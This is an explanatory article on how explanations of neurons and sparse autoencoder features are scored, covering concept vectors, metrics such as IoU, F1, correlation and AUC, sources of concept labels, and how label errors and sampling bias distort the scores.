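# Where concept labels come from when explanations of neurons are scored: labelled datasets, human raters, model pseudo-labels and generated inputs

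## What a concept vector is and how it is used to score a neuron

A neuron explanation is a short description, such as "dogs", of the inputs that activate a neuron. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks work internally, use these explanations to find out what a network has learned to detect, and they have been automating the work for about a decade. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* provided a machine-written explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. Most of the explanations were poor, though OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Because explanations are easy to produce and often wrong, anyone relying on one needs a way to measure how well it fits its neuron.

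To test whether "dogs" explains a neuron in an image classifier, an evaluator needs to know how strongly the neuron activates on each image and which images show a dog. Running 50,000 images through the network produces the activations and takes little compute. The dog labels have to come from another source, and getting them can be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that having people label 50,000 images for one neuron and one explanation costs about $600.

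With text, it may also be unclear what belongs on the list. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, discuss the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003", which leaves open whether 2000 itself counts and whether the phrase "the year before 2002" does. They remark that explanations "often need their own explanations", and in this case they chose to include the end points. They treat an explanation as a set of strings, infinite in principle, which the experimenter has to approximate with a finite set.

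### Units, activations and labels

Most of the vocabulary here comes from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), which fits 19 earlier studies into one mathematical framework, NeuronEval. The framework applies to units, which are any parts of a network that give one number per input. Units include neurons, channels of a convolutional network once each channel's grid of activations is pooled into a single value, and directions in activation space, which are fixed weighted sums of neurons. The framework does not cover larger components such as attention heads.

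Features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are units too, and an increasingly common kind. Single neurons often activate on several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature will have one meaning. In the form given by Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, an encoder turns the layer's activations $\mathbf{h}$ into features $\mathbf{z}$, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

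$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{b})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}$$

Training pushes $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ towards $\mathbf{h}$ while keeping most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ at zero. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is one feature and gives one number per input, so evaluators can score it the same way they score a neuron.

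Now let $\mathcal{D} = \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$ be the probing dataset, the inputs on which the comparison takes place. For unit $k$ in layer $l$ of a network $f$, the activation vector $a_k$ holds the unit's activation on every input. For an explanation $t$, the concept vector $c_t$ holds the probability that the concept is present:

$$[a_k]_i = f_k^{0:l}(x_i), \qquad [c_t]_i = \mathbb{P}(t \mid x_i)$$

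An entry of $c_t$ can be a 0 or 1 from an annotated dataset, the fraction of human raters who saw the concept in that input, or a model's estimate. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines a concept as a function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, and gives two ways to compute it: human annotation and SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. An evaluation is a function $s_M(a_k, c_t)$ of the two vectors, where $M$ names the metric.

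An explanation of this kind describes only what activates the unit, not what the activation does afterwards. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might advance a count of sentences, and "periods" describes its inputs equally well in both cases. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, therefore list output-based evaluation as a separate family. Huang and colleagues tested both inputs and outputs. To test outputs, they replaced a neuron's activation with its value on a different input and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their explanations suggested. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng consider the output side equally important, but their framework deals with the input side, as does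 everything that follows.

### The pets example

Several metrics need yes-or-no vectors, so an evaluator first binarizes the values, a step written $B(\cdot)$. The evaluator usually rounds the concept vector at 0.5. For the activation vector, the evaluator has to decide how strong an activation must be to count as a yes, and practice varies a good deal. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) kept the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, whereas Klotz and colleagues count anything above zero.

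With both vectors binary, the dot product $B(a_k)\cdot B(c_t)$ counts the inputs that activate the unit and contain the concept, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ counts the ones in a vector. That is enough for four metrics:

$$s_{\text{recall}}=\frac{B(a_k)\cdot B(c_t)}{\lVert B(a_k)\rVert_1}, \qquad s_{\text{precision}}=\frac{B(a_k)\cdot B(c_t)}{\lVert B(c_t)\rVert_1}$$

$$s_{\text{IoU}}=\frac{B(a_k)\cdot B(c_t)}{\lVert B(a_k)\rVert_1+\lVert B(c_t)\rVert_1-B(a_k)\cdot B(c_t)}, \qquad s_{F1}=\frac{2\,B(a_k)\cdot B(c_t)}{\lVert B(a_k)\rVert_1+\lVert B(c_t)\rVert_1}$$

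Recall is the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept. Precision is the share of inputs containing the concept that strongly activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both contain the concept and strongly activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates only on pets, so $B(a_k) = [1,1,1,0,0,0]$. Four candidate explanations score as follows.

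| Explanation | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For "dog", recall is 0.67 because two of the three activating images contain a dog, and precision is 1 because both dogs activate the neuron. Recall is 1 for both "animal" and "pet", since it doesn't count the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which are animals that don't activate the neuron. Precision is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Of the three metrics, only IoU ranks "pet", the right answer, above all the other concepts. F1 would do so too, since it equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$ and therefore always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU. Here F1 is 0.8 for "dog", 0.5 for "cat" and 0.67 for "animal".

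Recall depends only on the labels of the strongly activating inputs, which are three of the six images in this example and a far smaller share of a real dataset. Evaluators who pay for every label have relied on it for this reason.

Papers disagree about which ratio to call recall and which to call precision. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng take the activation as the truth and the concept label as a prediction of it, which they call the simulation framing, and Huang and colleagues define the terms in the same way. One can equally treat the neuron as a classifier for the concept, which swaps false positives with false negatives and therefore recall with precision. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, asked crowd workers to name the theme of a unit's 60 top images and to mark the images that did not fit it. They reported the share that fit as "precision",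 which is recall in the simulation framing. Yan and colleagues also use the classifier's naming in their later paper on faithful and stable explanations, so usage varies even within one team. Below, recall and precision have the meanings given in the table, whatever a given paper calls them.

### Metrics that use the size of the activation

Binarizing discards information, since a barely active neuron and a silent one may end up with the same zero. Pearson's correlation keeps the full activation vector:

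$$s_{\text{correlation}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\,\frac{\sum_i\big([a_k]_i-\mu(a_k)\big)\big([c_t]_i-\mu(c_t)\big)}{\sigma(a_k)\,\sigma(c_t)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a vector's mean and standard deviation. For the six images, with activations of 0 and 1, the correlation is 0.71 for "dog", 0.45 for "cat" and 1 for "pet". It is undefined for "animal" because that concept vector is constant, so its standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. To test "animal" by correlation, the evaluator would have to add at least one picture without an animal.

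The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) compares pairs of inputs. Draw at random one input $x_p$ that activates the unit and one input $x_q$ that does not. AUC is the chance that the first has the higher concept label, with ties counting half:

$$s_{\text{AUC}}=\Pr\big([c_t]_p>[c_t]_q\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big([c_t]_p=[c_t]_q\big)$$

Inverse AUC runs in the other direction. Draw one input $x_u$ with the concept and one input $x_v$ without it, and ask how often the first activates the unit more, with ties again counting half:

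$$s_{\text{inverse AUC}}=\Pr\big([a_k]_u>[a_k]_v\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big([a_k]_u=[a_k]_v\big)$$

AUC and inverse AUC can give different scores. On the same six images, "dog" scores 0.83 by AUC and 0.88 by inverse AUC. Papers often write "AUC" for either, so a reader has to check which vector determines the pairs.

Mean activation difference (MAD) is simpler. It subtracts the unit's average activation on inputs without the concept from its average on inputs with it:

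$$s_{\text{MAD}}=\frac{B(c_t)\cdot a_k}{\lVert B(c_t)\rVert_1}-\frac{(\mathbf{1}-B(c_t))\cdot a_k}{\lVert \mathbf{1}-B(c_t)\rVert_1}$$

For "dog" that is 1 minus 0.25, or 0.75. MAD is measured on each neuron's own activation scale, so a difference of 2 may be large for one neuron and trivial for another. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the difference by the standard deviation of the activations on inputs without the concept, so its figures are not interchangeable with those from the formula above.

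### Four places to get the labels

None of these formulas specifies where $c_t$ comes from. Published evaluations have used four sources.

An annotated dataset contains labels that people have already assigned, often for some other purpose. Bau and colleagues merged five such datasets into one, called Broden, in which most examples are labelled at the pixel level. They scored each unit by the intersection over union (IoU) between the region where it activates and the region that carries the label.

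Human raters create new labels for each explanation. In *Beyond Top Activations*, workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an explanation with 15 images at a time and selected the images that contained the concept.

Another model can predict the labels, which are then called pseudo-labels. OpenAI had GPT-4 read an explanation of a neuron and predict how strongly the neuron would activate at each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. OpenAI then correlated these predictions with the real activations.

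Finally, evaluators can generate inputs from a prompt that names the concept and use the prompt as the label. Kopf and colleagues gave the explanation to a text-to-image model and compared the neuron's activations on the generated images with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. They treated the control photographs as lacking the concept.

### What else varies between evaluations

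NeuronEval separates four components: the label source, the metric, the granularity of the vectors and the probing dataset. The evaluations described so far differ in several of these at once.

| Evaluation | Label source | Metric | Granularity | Probing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | annotated data | IoU | pixel | Broden |
| Zhou and colleagues | human raters | recall | whole image | each unit's top 60 images |
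| *Beyond Top Activations* | human raters | correlation | whole image | ImageNet photographs |
| OpenAI | language model | correlation | token | text from GPT-2's training corpus |
| Kopf and colleagues | prompts | inverse AUC, scaled MAD | whole image | generated images and control photographs |

If a neuron scores high in one row and low in another, the labels may not be the cause. The first and last rows, for instance, differ in all four components. A fair test of label sources has to hold the other three components fixed, and few studies do this.

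Each entry of the two vectors can stand for a whole image or a single pixel. With whole images, a photograph of a dog on a lawn is labelled 1 for both "dog" and "grass", so a neuron that activates on it matches both explanations. With pixels, a neuron that activates over the lawn matches "grass" but not "dog". The formulas are the same in both cases, but pixel labels are harder to obtain, and the neuron must have a spatial map of activations to compare them with.

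The probing dataset matters for two reasons. The first is coverage. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that neurons in the language model BERT that looked interpretable from their top inputs on one dataset seemed to do something completely different on another. The second is sampling error, which is largest when prevalence, the share of probing inputs that contain the concept, is low. If one image in a thousand contains the concept, a probing dataset of 50,000 images has 50 positives, and precision is an average over those 50. By the bound that Yan and colleagues derive, the measured precision can then differ from the true value by about 0.19 at 95% confidence, even if every label is correct.

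The margin grows if the explanation was chosen as the best of many candidates on the same data. For the best of 1,000 equally rare concepts, the same bound widens to about 0.33, because with that many candidates some will fit well by luck. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng therefore ask evaluators to score an explanation on different data from the data used to produce it.

### What "ground truth" can mean

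Papers in this field use "ground truth" for at least three things. Bau and colleagues use it for the pixel annotations in Broden, which describe images. In the same paper, they also use it for phrases that crowd workers had earlier written for individual units, which are opinions formed by looking at each unit's top images. Other work, including the checks in *CoSy*, uses it for the class names of neurons in a classifier's final layer. Engineers trained each of these neurons to respond to one class, such as "coffee mug", so the class name is the natural right answer. But classifiers make mistakes, so a neuron may not always respond as its class name suggests.

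An explanation can be wrong about a neuron even when the labels on the inputs are right. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the GPT-2 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's evaluation, and used the language model GPT-3.5 to help build test sentences for each. A manual check found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and they excluded the faulty ones they found. The explanations still reached a precision of only 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated on a sentence about a music class every Wednesday but not on one about Thursday's shopping. It also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

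Correct labels do not always expose a bad explanation, as they did in that case. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron that is said to detect lung opacity but actually responds to markings that one hospital puts on its films. If that hospital also sends in most of the patients with opacities, a concept vector for "lung opacity" will correlate well with the neuron's activations even if radiologists label every film correctly, and the wrong explanation will get a good score. Klotz and colleagues make the same point about SAE features, which can match an attribute's labels through co-occurrence or background cues, and they built pairs of images that differ in a single attribute to catch such cases. To catch the error in the X-ray example, the probing dataset would need films with the markings but no opacity, or with opacity but no markings, and more careful labelling cannot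 make up for their absence.

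## How errors in the labels change the score

A well-chosen probing dataset still gives a wrong score if its labels are wrong. The size of the error depends on how many labels are wrong and which inputs they belong to.

When an evaluator tests "dogs" as the explanation of a neuron, the image labels can contain several kinds of error. A random error is equally likely on every image. A missing label marks a photograph of a dog as having no dog, and an extra label marks a photograph without a dog as having one. An error is correlated with the neuron or the explanation if it tends to occur on particular inputs relevant to that neuron or explanation. For example, a labeller may overlook dogs seen from behind, and the neuron may not activate on those dogs either. These kinds overlap, since a missing label can be random or correlated.

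Random label errors pull a score towards the value that an unrelated explanation would get. Randomly missing labels lower recall, and randomly added labels lower precision. Correlated errors can raise a score as well as lower it, so a bad explanation may score well.

### Random errors and rare concepts

The effect of random errors on correlation follows from a short calculation. Let a share $p$ of the inputs contain the concept, and let the label source flip each label with probability $e$, independently of the unit's activation. The share of inputs with a positive label is then

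$$q = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With perfect labels, the average label is 1 on inputs with the concept and 0 on the rest, a difference of 1. With errors the two averages are $1-e$ and $e$, so the difference shrinks to $1-2e$, and the covariance between labels and activations shrinks by the same factor. The standard deviation of the labels changes from $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

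$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\,(1-2e)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

Realistic values are $e \approx 0.23$, the error rate of crowd workers according to *Beyond Top Activations*, and $p = 0.001$, the share of images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With these values the factor is about 0.04, so an explanation that fits its neuron perfectly would get a measured correlation of about 0.04 instead of 1. A majority vote among several raters helps less than one might expect, even if the raters err independently.

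| Labels from | Error rate | Factor at $p=0.5$ | Factor at $p=0.05$ | Factor at $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one rater | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| majority of three | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| majority of nine | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

In 50,000 images with 50 true positives, one rater finds about 38 of the 50 and adds about 11,500 false positives, so roughly one positive label in 300 is correct. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, gives this as the reason even a small error rate can ruin a correlation for a rare concept. By the formula, an error rate of 0.3% is enough to halve the correlation at $p=0.001$.

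Random label errors shrink the scores of rare concepts by a larger factor than those of common ones, which can change the ranking of explanations. Suppose a neuron activates only on flamingos, in a dataset where 0.1% of the images show a flamingo and 5% show a bird of some kind. With perfect labels, "flamingo" has a correlation of 1 and "bird" has 0.14. With one rater per image, the expected scores are 0.041 and 0.037. Sampling error alone is about 0.0045 for each of these figures even if the rater labels all 50,000 images, so "bird" could easily score higher than "flamingo", the correct explanation.

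Dividing the measured correlation by the factor would undo the shrinkage on average, but it would also multiply the sampling error by 25. The evaluator would also need to know $e$ very precisely, because at these values a mistake of 0.1 percentage points in $e$ shifts the estimate of $p$ by more than $p$ itself.

All of these figures assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but people are more likely to mistake a spoonbill for a flamingo than to mistake a truck for one. Errors may therefore distort the score for a rare concept less than the table suggests, because most images obviously lack the concept.

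Under the same assumptions, label errors worsen scores on other metrics by very different amounts. The next table gives the expected scores of an ideal unit, whose activation is 1 on every input with the concept and 0 on all others, when a single rater with an error rate of 0.23 supplies the labels.

| Metric | No errors | Errors, $p=0.5$ | Errors, $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
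| AUC | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.77 | 0.003 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.007 |
| Inverse AUC | 1 | 0.77 | 0.502 |
| MAD | 1 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

Recall and AUC group the inputs by activation, which the rater cannot get wrong. Precision, inverse AUC and MAD group them by label, so the 38 correctly labelled images disappear among 11,500 others. For inverse AUC there is a known formula. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), a machine learning paper, describes noisy labels by two shares: the share $\theta$ of true positives among inputs with a positive label, and the share $\theta'$ of true positives among inputs with a negative label. A result in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) then implies that

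$$s_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac12 = (\theta-\theta')\left(s_{\text{true}}-\tfrac12\right)$$

With clean labels, $\theta-\theta'$ is 1. In the flamingo example it is 0.003, which leaves inverse AUC almost at 0.5, the score of an unrelated unit. MAD is multiplied by the same 0.003. The factor for correlation is the geometric mean of 0.003 and the 0.54 that applies to AUC, which is why the effect on correlation falls between the effects on MAD and AUC.

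Nearly all random label errors on a rare concept are extra labels. Recall and AUC are insensitive to extra labels, so they resist these errors but cannot detect an explanation that is too broad.

### The missing labels and extra labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues measured this kind of blindness for 18 metrics in their NeuronEval framework. They start with a unit and the concept that explains it best, then damage the concept vector on purpose. In the missing labels test, they set each positive label to 0 with probability one half. In the extra labels test, they turn random negative labels into positive ones until there are about twice as many positives as before:

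$$[c_t^{+}]_i = 1 \ \text{ if } [c_t]_i = 1, \ \text{ otherwise } 1 \text{ with probability } \frac{\lVert c_t\rVert_1}{n-\lVert c_t\rVert_1}$$

The damaged label vector fits the unit worse than the original, so the score should fall. The tests imitate two common faults in explanations, which can be too narrow or too broad. "Black cat" misses at least half of the correct labels for a neuron that activates on all cats, and "animals" adds many wrong labels for a neuron that activates only on dogs.

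The researchers ran both tests on eight groups of real units, including neurons in image classifiers, units trained to detect bird attributes, and GPT-2 output neurons that predict common tokens. They also simulated ideal units at five prevalences between 0.0001 and about 0.5. The table shows the share of cases in which the score fell by more than 0.001, with every metric rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Metric | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, ideal units | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, ideal units |
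|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AUC | 95% | 100% | 59% | 60% |
| Top-and-random correlation | 88% | 100% | 60% | 44% |
| Precision | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| MAD | 60% | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A metric passes if the figure exceeds 90% in all four columns. F1, correlation, IoU, cosine similarity (correlation without subtracting the means) and the area under the precision-recall curve all pass. Recall fails the extra labels test because adding positive labels cannot reduce the number of activating inputs that have one, so recall never falls. Precision fails the other test because removing labels at random leaves its expected value unchanged. On real units, precision rises about as often as it falls, which is why its figure is 46%.

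AUC, inverse AUC and MAD fail because of rare concepts. If an ideal unit activates on exactly 50 of 50,000 inputs, the extra labels test adds 50 wrong labels, which halves precision. But those 50 are only 0.1% of the inputs that do not activate the unit. When AUC compares an activating input with a non-activating one, the non-activating input still has the correct label in 999 of 1,000 comparisons, so AUC only drops from 1 to 0.9995. If one input in ten contained the concept, it would drop to 0.94.

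Conversely, the missing labels test removes 25 of the 50 labels. Those 25 inputs join 49,950 true negatives, where they barely affect an average or a comparison, so inverse AUC and MAD both stay above 0.999. For the same unit, F1 falls to 0.67 and correlation to 0.71 in both tests, and these values hardly change as the concept becomes rarer.

Real units follow the same pattern. In the bird dataset, where each attribute appears in at least 5% of the images, AUC fell for more than 90% of the units in the extra labels test, and inverse AUC fell for all of them in the missing labels test. These figures were 30% and 21% for the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, and 44% and 34% for GPT-2's output neurons, so the problem is not specific to images. It matters most for SAE features, because they are trained to activate rarely.

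The percentages depend on the choice of 0.001 as the threshold. With a threshold of 0.0001, inverse AUC gives the correct result for 78% of the ImageNet units in the missing labels test instead of 21%. But for any threshold, the fall in inverse AUC will be too small to reach it if the concept is rare enough, whereas the fall in F1 for an ideal unit stays near one third. An evaluator who labels a sample of inputs also cannot detect a difference of 0.0005, because sampling error is far larger.

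Random additions may not resemble the mistakes that explanations really make, so Oikarinen and colleagues also ran the test using WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. Instead of adding random labels, they replaced each ImageNet class with the smallest broader class that contains it. Recall still never fell, and F1 and correlation still fell for over 99% of the units. AUC fell for only 52% of the units, though this was better than the 17% with random labels, perhaps because a broader class can contain many more images than the narrow one.

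The tests treat a damaged concept vector as a bad explanation, but poor labels can produce exactly the same vector for a good explanation. A metric that passes both tests will therefore give a correct explanation a lower score when its labels are poor, and an evaluator cannot tell from the score alone whether the explanation or the labels caused it. For this reason, evaluations with generated inputs, which leave many labels missing, tend to use inverse AUC or MAD.

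Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how labels from a real source affect the metrics. They took 1,400 units in an ImageNet classifier whose correct explanations they knew and paired each unit with every candidate explanation. They then measured how reliably the correct pairs outscored the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is close to 0. They ran this test on the same images with ImageNet's labels and then with pseudo-labels from SigLIP.

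| Metric | ImageNet labels | SigLIP pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.58 |

AUC hardly changed and inverse AUC fell by a third, roughly as the calculation for random errors predicts. Recall improved, which is harder to explain by random errors. With correct labels, "animal" gets at least as high a recall as "dog" for a dog neuron. SigLIP may give vague terms lower scores than exact ones, which would break ties in favour of the right answer. Even with the noisier labels, AUC only matched correlation, which did better with clean ones.

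### Top-and-random sampling

Correlation fails the extra labels test if the evaluator computes it on the wrong sample. A small random sample takes little work to label but will usually contain no example of a rare concept, so OpenAI scored its GPT-2 explanations on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts. This method is called top-and-random sampling, and Oikarinen and colleagues list two studies of SAE features that used it.

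In their own version, Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the 0.2% that activated the unit most, plus 25 chosen at random. Suppose the concept is present in one input in a thousand. The extra labels test then puts a wrong label on one further input in a thousand, and the chance that the 25 random inputs include at least one of these is $1-0.999^{25}$, or about 2.5%. The other 97.5% of samples contain no wrong label, so the score stays the same. In the simulation, the score fell in 2.7% of trials at that prevalence, close to the calculated figure, and in 93% at a prevalence of one in ten.

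A sample of top-activating and random inputs mostly tests whether the explanation fits the strongest activations, as recall does. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found low precision and recall for explanations that OpenAI had scored at 0.8 or more.

The same concern applies to other samples. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, scores explanations of SAE features by giving a language model an explanation and asking which of several texts activate the feature. It draws activating texts from every tenth of the feature's activation range, so that weak activations count too, and adds twenty random texts that do not activate the feature. If 1% of non-activating texts contain the concept in the explanation, a sample of twenty has only an 18% chance of including one, so an explanation that is too broad will usually not receive a lower score.

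An evaluator can correct the bias from oversampling by weighting each input by its natural probability divided by its probability of entering the sample. A random input then counts far more than a top-activating one. The weights also restore the concept's low prevalence, which makes the score more sensitive to random label errors again. In an unweighted sample that is half positives, one rater with an error rate of 0.23 would reduce the correlation only to 0.54 of its true value.

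### Why correlated errors are worse

Medical researchers have long had to judge new tests against older, imperfect ones, and have worked out what happens when both tests fail on the same patients. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example that applies directly to neurons. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 images contain a concept and a neuron activates on 1,600 of those 2,000, so its recall is 0.80. A label source finds only 1,000 of the 2,000 and doesn't label any images that lack the concept. If it misses images at random, the neuron activates on about 800 of the 1,000, and its measured recall is still 0.80. Now suppose the source tends to miss the same images as the neuron, with a correlation of 0.4 between their misses. The neuron then activates on 960 of the 1,000, and its recall appears to be 0.96.

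*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reports that independent errors in the reference labels commonly make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better. Independent errors in concept labels therefore tend to make an explanation's score too low, which at least does not lead anyone to trust a bad explanation.

Collecting more labels per image reduces random errors, because independent mistakes rarely coincide. If each rater has an error rate of 0.23, a majority of nine is wrong on about 3% of images. But if an image misleads each rater with probability 0.6, a majority of nine will be wrong 73% of the time, and a majority of a hundred will almost always be wrong. A model that labels the same image twice usually repeats its answer, so the second label usually adds nothing.

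Some images seem to mislead most people. *Beyond Top Activations* also tested a model in which each image-concept pair has its own error rate. The distribution of error rates that best fitted the workers' ratings was Beta(0.75, 2.5), which has a mean of 0.23 but has about 12% of its mass above one half. If this held for every image in the probing dataset, a majority vote among an unlimited number of raters would still get about 12% of the labels wrong. At a prevalence of 0.001, the measured correlation would then be at most about 0.07 times the true one, even if the errors were unrelated to the neuron. This is probably too pessimistic, since most photographs without a flamingo are easy to label, and the simpler model with a single error rate gave slightly better estimates.

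Label errors can also depend on the explanation being scored. *Beyond Top Activations* warns that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require expert knowledge. If raters recognise "bird" reliably but "spoonbill" poorly, the simpler explanation has an advantage unrelated to the neuron. Hiring more raters with the same knowledge will not remove that advantage.

Using the same model to choose explanations and to label the data can have a similar effect. One method in that study, Linear Explanations, had used SigLIP's pseudo-labels to choose its explanations. On neurons from a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, its average correlation was 0.102 when the labels came from human ratings alone, against 0.093 for its closest rival, CLIP-Dissect, a difference well within chance. When the researchers combined the same ratings with SigLIP's predictions, the scores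 were 0.245 and 0.157, and the difference became statistically significant. SigLIP's predictions may have added the same mistakes to the labels that it had introduced into the explanations, which would raise the method's score. They may instead have reduced noise that had hidden a real lead, and the scores alone don't show which happened.

Label errors can bias comparisons between explanation methods. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated a similar problem in medicine, where two tests are compared using an imperfect reference. In most realistic cases, the imperfect reference had a limited effect on the estimated difference between the tests. The bias was strong only when one test shared its errors with the reference and the other did not. The same problem arises whenever the model that supplies the labels also helped to produce one method's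 explanations. The evaluator would then need labels from an unrelated source to find out how much of that method's lead is real.

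## Labels from annotated datasets

Labels from an annotated dataset have an advantage over a model's predictions because people assigned them before anyone proposed an explanation for the neuron, so the explanation method cannot have influenced them. They can also be reused without further annotation. After running the images through a network once, an evaluator can compare every neuron with every labelled concept. But the evaluator can only test concepts labelled in the dataset, and only on the images it contains.

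### Network Dissection and Broden

Bau and colleagues wanted labels for everything from colours to whole scenes, and no single dataset had them, so they built Broden by combining ADE (scenes, objects and parts), Pascal-Context (objects), Pascal-Part (parts), OpenSurfaces (materials) and the Describable Textures Dataset. They merged labels that shared a synonym, dropped positional words such as "left", and excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Software assigned the colour labels, choosing one of eleven names for each pixel, so not all of Broden's labels come directly from people.

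The dataset includes only concepts with at least ten images, a total of 1,197 according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study. A colour appears in 59,250 images on average and a scene in only 38, so scores for scenes have a much larger sampling error.

Network Dissection tests each channel of a convolutional network as if it were a tool for outlining a concept. For unit $k$, it first finds the threshold $T_k$ that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It then enlarges the unit's coarse activation map to the size of the image and keeps the region at or above $T_k$, called $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the score is

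$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums include only images that have at least one label in the same category as $c$. In a merged dataset, a texture photograph without object labels may still show a chair, and including it would count the chair as absent.

The unit takes the concept with the highest IoU as its label, and counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04. The 0.5% threshold limits how high the IoU can be. If a concept covers 5% of the image area and a unit's active region covers 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if the active region lies entirely inside the concept. For a concept that covers more than about 12.5% of the area, the maximum is below 0.04. A unit that activates only on sky could therefore fail to count as a sky detector in a dataset of landscapes. Bau and colleagues found that changing the 0.04 cut-off changed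 the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

Crowd workers also checked the labels. They saw 15 highlighted image patches per unit and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The check covered only units for which workers had agreed with an earlier human-written phrase. The network was AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise places.

| Layer | Human-written phrase accepted | Network Dissection label accepted |
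|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 (highest) | 91% | 71% |

At the lowest layer, people could describe many units that Broden's colour and texture labels did not capture. Some disagreements in higher layers were less clear-cut. For one fourth-layer unit, the human description was "horizontal lines" and the Network Dissection label was "crosswalk". Both may fit the same patches, but only "horizontal lines" predicts that the unit would activate on a photograph of window blinds.

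### Class labels, bird attributes and tokens

Pixel labels take a lot of work, and many evaluations use labels for whole images instead. INVERT, a 2023 method by Bykov and colleagues, uses labelled images. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, it scores explanations by inverse AUC. INVERT's concepts can be ImageNet classes or broader classes built from them with WordNet. The concept vector for "dog" marks every image whose class is a breed of dog.

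The broader classes matter more than they might seem to. Suppose a neuron activates on every dog and on nothing else. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds and about 400 are animals, which gives these scores:

| Explanation | Share of images | Correlation | Inverse AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador retriever | 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| dog | 12% | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 40% | 0.45 | 0.65 |

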